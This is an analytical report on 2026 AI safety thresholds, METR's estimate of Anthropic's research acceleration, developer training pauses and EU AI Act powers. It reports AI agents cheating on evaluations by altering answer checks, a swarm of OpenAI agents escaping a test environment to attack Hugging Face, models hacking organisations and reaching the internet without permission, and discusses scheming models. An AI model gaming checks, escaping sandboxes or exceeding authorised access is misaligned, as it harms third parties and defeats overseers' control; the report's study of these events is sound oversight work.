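| Staff estimates of their own productivity with AI | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Opus 5.5 documentation | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
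| METR's estimate from benchmark scores | November 2026 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | November 2026 | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, according to the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale of automation levels from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that more than 90 percent of the company's AI research now involves AI either collaborating with people or leading tasks under supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may share the blind spots of the models doing the work. Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went on as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the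 other tasks would increase that speed, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

Staff estimates have the opposite problem, because they concern speed, but only the speed of individuals. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

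METR had been just as sceptical when a survey supported a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report based its argument about the risk from automated research partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In its May review, METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI automates research fully.

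In its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude could not yet double the pace of AI progress by itself, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. METR, which also saw a private version of the report and other internal data, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, so readers cannot tell how large the understatement was.

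The November result also surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People with such different expectations will draw different conclusions from an estimate with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

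The dispute is about the doubling test. Few people claim that Claude can already replace Anthropic's research staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them.

METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate may not meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because the two use different baselines. METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, over at least three generations of models, that Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. METR acknowledged that growth in its baseline years may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was 20 percent faster, a doubling by METR's measure would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline rate.

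Comparing progress with what it would be without AI is harder still, because nobody can observe that rate. METR's figures allow a rough estimate. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual rate is about 1.7 times that (2 / 1.2). If progress has tripled, the actual rate is about 2.1 times the rate without AI (3 / 1.4). With AI's share held at 80 percent, progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate to be at least double both the old rate and the rate without AI. METR called the 80 percent figure very uncertain, and if AI caused all of the increase, doubling the old rate would be enough.

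Going by METR's central figures, Anthropic has probably not yet observed the doubling its policy describes. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. METR found no large bottleneck, though it was unsure of that finding, and it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. With the rate already close to double and still rising, it is hard to see how a developer could avoid expecting a doubling.

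Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. That was her own reading of the report and the policy, not a finding by METR. In a separate review, METR had called it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic disagreed within days, in documentation for Mythos 5.2 that did not count the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz objected that, after METR's report, the company could not say this with confidence. Part of the disagreement is about which model to assess. METR's highest estimate includes a newer internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of that model's predecessor, and METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released. Mowshowitz considered the two models reasonably close. The distinction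 should matter little, because the doubling test concerns the pace of progress at the company, which also uses its unreleased models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. Under that policy, only Anthropic's own determination can trigger the measures required when a threshold is crossed, though Cotra's view and METR's estimates may embarrass the company.

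### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, shows that even a numerical result from one tester can leave room for dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. That is far more than any buffer developers have proposed would cover.

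How a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four, perhaps by altering the code that checks its answers. Its success rate is 30 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50 percent (three of six) if the tester leaves out the cheated runs, and 70 percent if the tester counts them as successes. The tasks are therefore too long for the model under the first rule, exactly at its horizon under the second and well within it under the third.

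There are arguments for counting a cheated run as a failure, leaving it out, or counting it as a success. A cheated run does not show that the model can do the task, so calling it a failure seems strict and fair, but the model might have been able to finish honestly if it had tried. Leaving out cheated runs avoids guessing about them, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, in which case leaving those runs out would overstate its ability. Few people would accept a cheated run as evidence of useful engineering, yet finding a way around a check is a skill that matters in a cyber attack.

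A tripwire of 40 hours, about a working week, would be either far away or long past, depending on how cheating is counted. A policy that sets a time-horizon threshold therefore has to include a rule for counting cheating, and the developer should settle that rule before anyone knows the score. The policy should also describe how testers look for cheating, since any cheating they miss counts as success.

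### Why the same result divides people

People can also agree on a test result and still disagree about whether to act. For example, a hypothetical developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10 percent. Its test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. Because the test is three times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one, a positive result triples the odds of danger from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25 percent chance. A positive result from a second test, equally accurate and independent, triples the odds again to 9:9, or 50 percent.

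A second test that tends to make the same mistakes adds much less evidence. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the safe models that the original test wrongly flagged and 97 percent of the dangerous models that the original correctly flagged. Two positive results then raise the chance that a model is dangerous to only 26 percent. The table compares a party that acts when this chance is above 20 percent with one that acts when it is above 33 percent.

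| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Acts above 20 percent | Acts above 33 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10 percent | No | No |
| One positive result | 25 percent | Yes | No |
| Two positives from independent tests | 50 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Two positives from closely related tests | 26 percent | Yes | No |
| One positive and one negative from independent tests | 5 percent | No | No |

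Two parties can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to limit a model, because they differ about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks that ignoring a real danger is four times as bad as limiting a safe model should support limits when the probability of danger is above 20 percent, while someone who thinks it is only twice as bad should support them above 33 percent. A regulator and a company about to launch a product could easily differ by that much.

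Starting beliefs matter too. A sceptic who begins at 5 percent reaches 14 percent after one positive result and 32 percent after two independent ones, which is still just short of the higher threshold. So the sceptic and the worried party could still disagree after two correct and independent warnings.

If AI systems generate many variants of one test, the results will mostly repeat one another, like the related tests in the table. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the original test flagged only 5 percent of safe models instead of 30, a single positive would raise the chance of danger from 10 percent to 67, and both parties would act. AI systems are most useful here when they help people rule out innocent explanations or find a different kind of evidence, such as signs of real-world misuse.

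### Thresholds that moved or had little effect

Critics say developers have passed earlier thresholds without taking the steps they had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this case in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3. In 2023 the company had promised to define Level 4, including early-warning tests, by the time it reached Level 3, but it had not published those tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later revisions. The company also said its current policy defined capability thresholds for Level 4.

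The changelog in version 3.4 supports part of each account. In March 2025, two months before the release, Anthropic disclosed in writing that it had decided not to keep the promise because thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. But it made this change before the promise came due, which is when a commitment is supposed to bind. In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the Level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

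Anthropic did introduce classifiers to block dangerous biology requests, and it credits its policy with pushing it to build them. But the safeguards had a serious gap. San Juan 8 reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, some traffic from outside contractors who were rating Anthropic's models bypassed the biological classifiers. About 50,000 people took part, in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later found 1,197 conversations of possible concern, reviewed the relevant ones by hand and saw no clearly worrying use that gave significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because it had relied on a safeguard that was switched off for some of this traffic.

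For automated research, the problem is that Anthropic removed a threshold that a late-2026 model would arguably meet. Version 2.1 of its policy set that threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and Claude leads a quarter of the company's AI research under supervision. The doubling test that replaced the threshold is harder to reach and harder to measure.

Crossing the current threshold would change less than its prominence suggests, because many of the measures Anthropic plans for it, including the AI search of development records and automated red-teaming, are already on its roadmap with their own dates. A crossing would make outside review compulsory for any Risk Report with significant redactions. Anthropic would also take on some conditional promises, such as delaying development if it had a clear lead over its rivals and could not make a strong argument that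 catastrophic risk was contained. A model counts as having crossed only "if we conclude" that it has, so whether outsiders must check Anthropic's interpretation of ambiguous evidence depends on that interpretation. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review even if no model has crossed the threshold.

### Ways to act on ambiguous evidence

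In biology, Anthropic acted once it could no longer rule out the danger. This avoids waiting for proof that may never come, and it worked because the Level 3 safeguards were manageable. Applying safeguards to every uncertain case is harder when they are more demanding. Anthropic has said that one developer may be unable to meet higher levels alone, citing a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

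Such a rule also needs a numerical threshold. In the example above, a negative result still leaves a 1.6 percent chance of danger, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough to count as ruling out danger. If strong models always pass the quick tests, the precaution becomes permanent. A permanent filter on biology questions may be acceptable, but few developers would accept a permanent ban on using new models for research.

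Graded thresholds attach smaller consequences to earlier and easier findings, so less depends on any one disputed judgement. A developer might require outside review at a speed-up of 1.3 times, limits on unsupervised research by AI systems at 1.6, and a halt to larger training runs at 2. METR's estimate would already have triggered at least the review, whatever its exact value. Anthropic writes in its policy that adding earlier thresholds of this kind "may be sensible", but it has not added any, and its two-level version of 2025 was closer to a graded system. Adding levels also creates more boundaries to dispute.

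Numerical thresholds make disputes easier to see but do not end them. People still disagree about the doubling test's baseline, the index, the share due to AI and whether expectations count. A useful numerical rule would settle all of these in advance and specify how to treat uncertainty. For example, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have triggered a rule that acts when the upper end passes 2, but not one that waits for the lower end to pass 2. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to act unnecessarily or to fail to act when needed, and a company that chooses after seeing the estimate will be tempted to pick the convenient rule.

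Under a safety case, the burden of proof falls on the developer rather than its critics, so ambiguous evidence delays the developer. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2026, when it replaced most fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that its systems are safe. But it applies the requirement to itself only under certain conditions, having withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such a flexible standard, in a document the company can change at any time, ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The method therefore works only if someone other than the developer can reject a weak argument.

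The remaining option is for outsiders to set and judge the thresholds. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, WPXI reports. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

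Outside judges would face the same ambiguous evidence, and they might disagree with each other, be too cautious, or be too close to the industry. But they would not be selling the model or choosing the wording after seeing the results. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold in the same month that it raised $81 billion on the stock market. The timing doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to make it.

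An outside judge also needs the power to see and use the evidence. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it access to their models. Mowshowitz reports that METR held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff and received most of the data it asked for. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and METR could respond only by saying that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

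## What developers did when the evidence arrived

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued that even catching a model trying to escape might not make its developer stop. If-then commitments rest on the hope that companies will change course once they have evidence of danger, and an escape attempt is about the strongest such evidence a company could get. Yet a company could easily find reasons to carry on. If nobody knows why the model did it, some staff will call it a fluke. If the model does much of the company's research, switching it off would greatly slow that work, and a rival a few months behind may be building a model with the same fault.

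Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* is about how to limit the damage if developers knowingly deploy models that pretend to cooperate while secretly working against them. Redwood thought that such a developer might still put a much larger share of its resources into the problem. So a company may respond to the evidence by fixing what it can without stopping.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since limited their own work often enough that the prediction can be compared with what happened. Several of the cases concern GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026. The last case concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

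| Limit | Evidence and who found it | Threshold set in advance? | From finding to action | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic's biology tests could no longer rule out danger | Yes | In place when the model came out | Still in force |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra and holds its release, August 2026 | OpenAI's early evidence of "Critical" cyber ability | Yes | Same day | 27 days, until release |
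| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Hugging Face detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents | Not for the break-in | Some work at once; training pause announced 28 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training, August 2026 | Anthropic's review of its records found three break-ins | No | Within about a month | Several weeks for the training |
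| OpenAI pauses training of its strongest models, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet without permission | No | Within five days | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | None cited | Before the planned October release | Open-ended |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | None, by Anthropic's account | No | Does not apply | At least until January |

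### Limits triggered by a threshold

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was comparatively easy. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards already running. These blocked some answers about biology and required Anthropic to protect the model's weights better, but Anthropic could still release the model. It later wrote that it had put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. The episode is therefore a weak test of Shlegeris's argument, which is about what a company does when acting on the evidence requires a large sacrifice.

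On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have cyber abilities at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing development of one of its own models because of cyber risk.

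The restrictions affected everyday research. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI put its strictest controls on Astra, extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and kept a significant number of jobs paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", so the company was unlikely to have concluded that Astra was weaker than it feared. The safeguards had changed instead, which is how an if-then commitment is meant to end.

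OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, built the safeguards and judged them good enough. In the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The dispute matters because someone inside the company has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, which is probably easier for a team whose only job is to look for danger.

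### Limits that followed a breach

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

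Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, emphasised that the agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, but he also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

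Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the attack, detecting an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to the message board, and found the board only after the breach. Developers now hope to have AI systems read such records, so faster assessment could have removed much of this delay.

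OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any job that could run code or reach the internet. It then restored a more limited route and checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it restarted under the new safety and security requirements described in its *Path to Astra*.

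Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes the delay to research.

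It is unclear how much the breach contributed to the training pause. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI cited both the breach and early evidence about Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a judgement by managers, and nobody outside the company could have predicted from a test score when they would make it.

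The breach also seems to have prompted other companies to check their own records. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, presumably mostly with software, and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty evaluations dated back to April, so some of the evidence may have been in the logs for three months.

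Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Other developers took longer to disclose what their models had done. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not report it until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

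OpenAI paused faster the next time. Lotz reported that the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. The monitoring OpenAI had added in August may have helped it notice the incident, and having already paused once probably made the decision easier.

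### Limits without a breach

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that tests alone can stop a product launch. The company halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

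No capability threshold would have caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was how it tended to behave rather than what it could do. The decision also came eight days after a model had escaped onto the internet, so OpenAI's managers were probably less willing than usual to take a chance on a badly behaved model.

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. This delay differs from all the others because the company says no security incident, or credible concern of one, prompted it. Anthropic moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and began setting up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the company would extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied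 with its progress by January.

Investors already knew about the delay from Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, which, as Tech Trenches points out, described a decision to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Ten days after that filing, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The published finding therefore cannot have prompted the decision, although Anthropic's managers could see much of the same data earlier.

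People outside Anthropic cannot check the length of the delay because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when training begins. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The six-week delay may have very little effect on capability. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought the model slightly underestimated the setback. Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, so it can keep improving its existing models and will start the new run with better methods than it would have had in November.

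The delay is still a good trade if Anthropic really gets six weeks of extra safety and security work for three days of lost capability. In Carlsmith's terms, it does little to hold the frontier back, but it may extend the range of systems the company can build safely. Amodei made a similar case for slowing down in general. He thought the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to learn much from, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models behave badly in ways that can be studied, so researchers could make better use of the time.

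### Whether incidents moved developers more than tests

Developers stopped training after a breach, but after a test result they mostly added safeguards or held back a release, although OpenAI's finding about Astra also slowed that model's development. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but it rests on only seven cases, some of them overlapping, and may not hold in general.

There are good reasons to expect it. A breach has a victim who can speak publicly, whereas a company can keep a test result to itself or argue about it for months. A breach also shows both that a model could break into another company and that it would. Finally, it exposes a fault in the developer's own systems, and OpenAI would have been reckless to keep training agents in an environment it knew they could leave.

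The publicly known cases may exaggerate the difference, since companies have little reason to announce that they held back a product after a bad test. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was longer than any completed pause in the table, and it began months before anyone reported the summer's breaches.

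If breaches are the stronger trigger, if-then commitments are taking effect later than their designers intended. Karnofsky's tripwire was supposed to go off before a model could do serious harm, and a break-in at another company is already harm. AI systems could help by finding small failures early, such as an unauthorised message board or an agent probing the limits of its test environment. Because these failures are real events, they may persuade managers more than a benchmark score would, and finding them in the logs does far less harm than waiting for a victim to report a breach.

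Shlegeris's prediction was partly wrong about 2026, because OpenAI did stop some training once it knew that its agents had broken out of their test environment. But it stopped only what it had to repair, kept its products running and resumed its largest run within six weeks of announcing the breach. Redwood's milder alternative, in which the developer carries on while spending much more on the problem, describes this response well.

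His argument has not yet been tested in the hardest case. A developer loses the most by stopping when AI systems do most of its research, and Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's. According to METR, the agents at Hugging Face were also trying to score well on a test, not to escape their developer permanently. A company whose research depended on such agents might be more tempted to treat the incident as a fault to patch.

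### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to scale outran its safety procedures, whatever its rivals did. That was an unusually strong answer to this temptation, but the company removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic said its original plan had depended on outside help that never came. It had expected some later safeguards, such as protecting a model from misuse by hostile states, to be difficult or impossible for one company, but had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate. Instead, ambiguous test results weakened its public case, the political climate turned against regulation, and a company acting alone still could not achieve the highest safeguards. Under the old promise, a model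 that needed those safeguards could have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely while others continued.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

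Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its competitors. The company says it will delay development when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In June 2026 it also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one company would always refuse.

These commitments cover a developer that is far ahead and an industry that has agreed to slow down together. They don't cover a close race between companies that have no agreement. Amodei himself describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so this is the usual case. It is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

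Critics of voluntary policies see the change as confirming their long-held suspicion that a company will gather any amount of information about risk as long as it can still pursue its main goal of training and releasing stronger models. The timing adds weight to this view, because Anthropic dropped the promise before a model had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and continuing development.

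Defenders of these policies reply that people expected too much of them. The policies' designers mainly wanted to make safeguards a condition of launching products, spread good practice and give lawmakers something to copy. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one leads development, so METR's 2023 clause let a developer continue past its own limit if it openly admitted the danger. Defenders also argue that a company that admits it can't keep a promise informs the public better than one that quietly reinterprets it.

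The defence is persuasive about a long pause in a close race but weaker about short ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped valuable work in 2026 without losing their place among the leading developers. A narrower promise, such as a fixed pause after any serious breach, might have been feasible. Anthropic's present position is that it will decide for itself whether to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would find this out. Amodei's assurance does not specify the evidence in advance, which an if-then commitment is supposed to do.

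### Why stopping alone is hard

Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to rush to superintelligence also shows when fear of a rival is a good reason to continue. Suppose for simplicity that each country believes it would get there first if it rushed. The table gives one country's estimate of the chance of human extinction in each case.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
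| It waits | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| It rushes | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Let q be the chance that the rival rushes. Rushing then carries a risk of 50 percent whatever the rival does, and the risk of waiting is:

risk of waiting = 60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q

Waiting is safer when 10 + 50q is less than 50, that is, when q is below 0.8. So the country should wait unless it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will rush.

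Losing the race may be bad in other ways too. If the country thinks living under its rival's superintelligence would be as bad as another 30 points of extinction risk, the 60 in the table becomes 90 and the break-even value of q falls to 0.5. The country should still wait if it thinks its rival is more likely to wait than to rush.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave. Trust can solve the problem, because nobody gains by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps.

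A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The same race can become one if the countries think the danger is small. Suppose a country believes rushing would raise the risk only from 10 to 12 percent, and values victory as much as a 5-point cut in that risk. Rushing is then equivalent to a 7 percent risk and waiting to a 10 percent risk, so the country rushes even if it is certain its rival will wait. If the rival reasons the same way, both may end up worse off than if both had waited.

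Convincing evidence of danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, by persuading each side that winning recklessly would hurt it too. Each side then needs evidence about the other. Better tests of models supply evidence of danger, but only inspection or some other kind of verification can supply evidence about the other side.

Companies are in a harder position than the two countries. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, while its investors would bear the cost of losing the race, which makes the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. There are also more of them. A developer that is 80 percent sure that each of four rivals will wait, and treats their decisions as independent, should put the chance that all four wait at 41 percent. That is below the break-even value of 0.5 in one version of the example, so in that version the developer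 should rush.

Carlsmith thinks restraint remains necessary even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they still need time to do it. Lifland goes much further than Amodei. He estimates that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowing down, which is longer than the American lead over China and so probably requires an international agreement.

### What rivals did during the pauses

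Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not announce a matching pause when OpenAI paused in August. It said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. But Anthropic said it had also halted some tests and paused some training that summer, so the companies' actions were more alike than their statements suggested.

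Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's next pause and ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Two more models followed on 9 November. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the releases did not contradict him, but they gave OpenAI little reassurance that a longer pause would be safe.

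OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded to Anthropic's November delay within hours, with an essay proposing shared safety standards and their evolving limits on superintelligence. Lotz, who reported on the essay, mentions no matching delay at OpenAI. Investors did not seem troubled by Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although funds that track a major index also had to buy the stock that day.

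These episodes suggest that a developer can stop for a few weeks without disaster. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. But the episodes do not show whether a rival would exploit a serious pause. These pauses were short and partial, and developers kept most of their research going, so a rival had little to gain by rushing and little reason to pause too.

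### Evaluators inside the companies

In a stag hunt, each side needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Amodei's September plan therefore began with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. His precedent was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

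Embedded evaluators could answer some of the doubts about the pauses. An evaluator with access to the computing schedule could see when Anthropic's next pretraining run had been due to start, and whether the freed staff moved to safety work. An evaluator at OpenAI might have asked what the agents were writing to one another. Outside reviewers who arrive for three weeks after a breach are much less likely to find such things before they cause harm.

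Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz blamed the evaluators' incomplete access on intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to hide, and which makes full access expensive and annoying. This makes verification between rivals difficult, because the records that would prove a company has slowed its research would often also show a competitor how that research is done.

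An evaluator who reports to the public can make breaking a promise more damaging for a company, but cannot stop a training run. The company still decides what to do with the evaluator's findings, and it can limit what the evaluator publishes. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and also wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and deployment. He concedes that officials would face disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would rather have a government make them than a company assessing the risks of its own product.

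## Whether evidence moves governments to impose limits

A developer that stops alone has to worry about its rivals, but a government can make every company under its jurisdiction stop at once. It needs an official with the legal power to act on a finding of danger and enough political will to use that power. By 2026, the powers lawmakers had written specifically for AI were mostly weak, but in June of that year the US government still forced two leading models offline within days of their release.

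### What existing laws do with a finding of danger

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the clearest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer therefore produces most of the evidence, but the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation, for example after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

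If that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, a developer that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act does not expressly allow the European Commission to stop a training run. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each developer judges this itself, using criteria it wrote.

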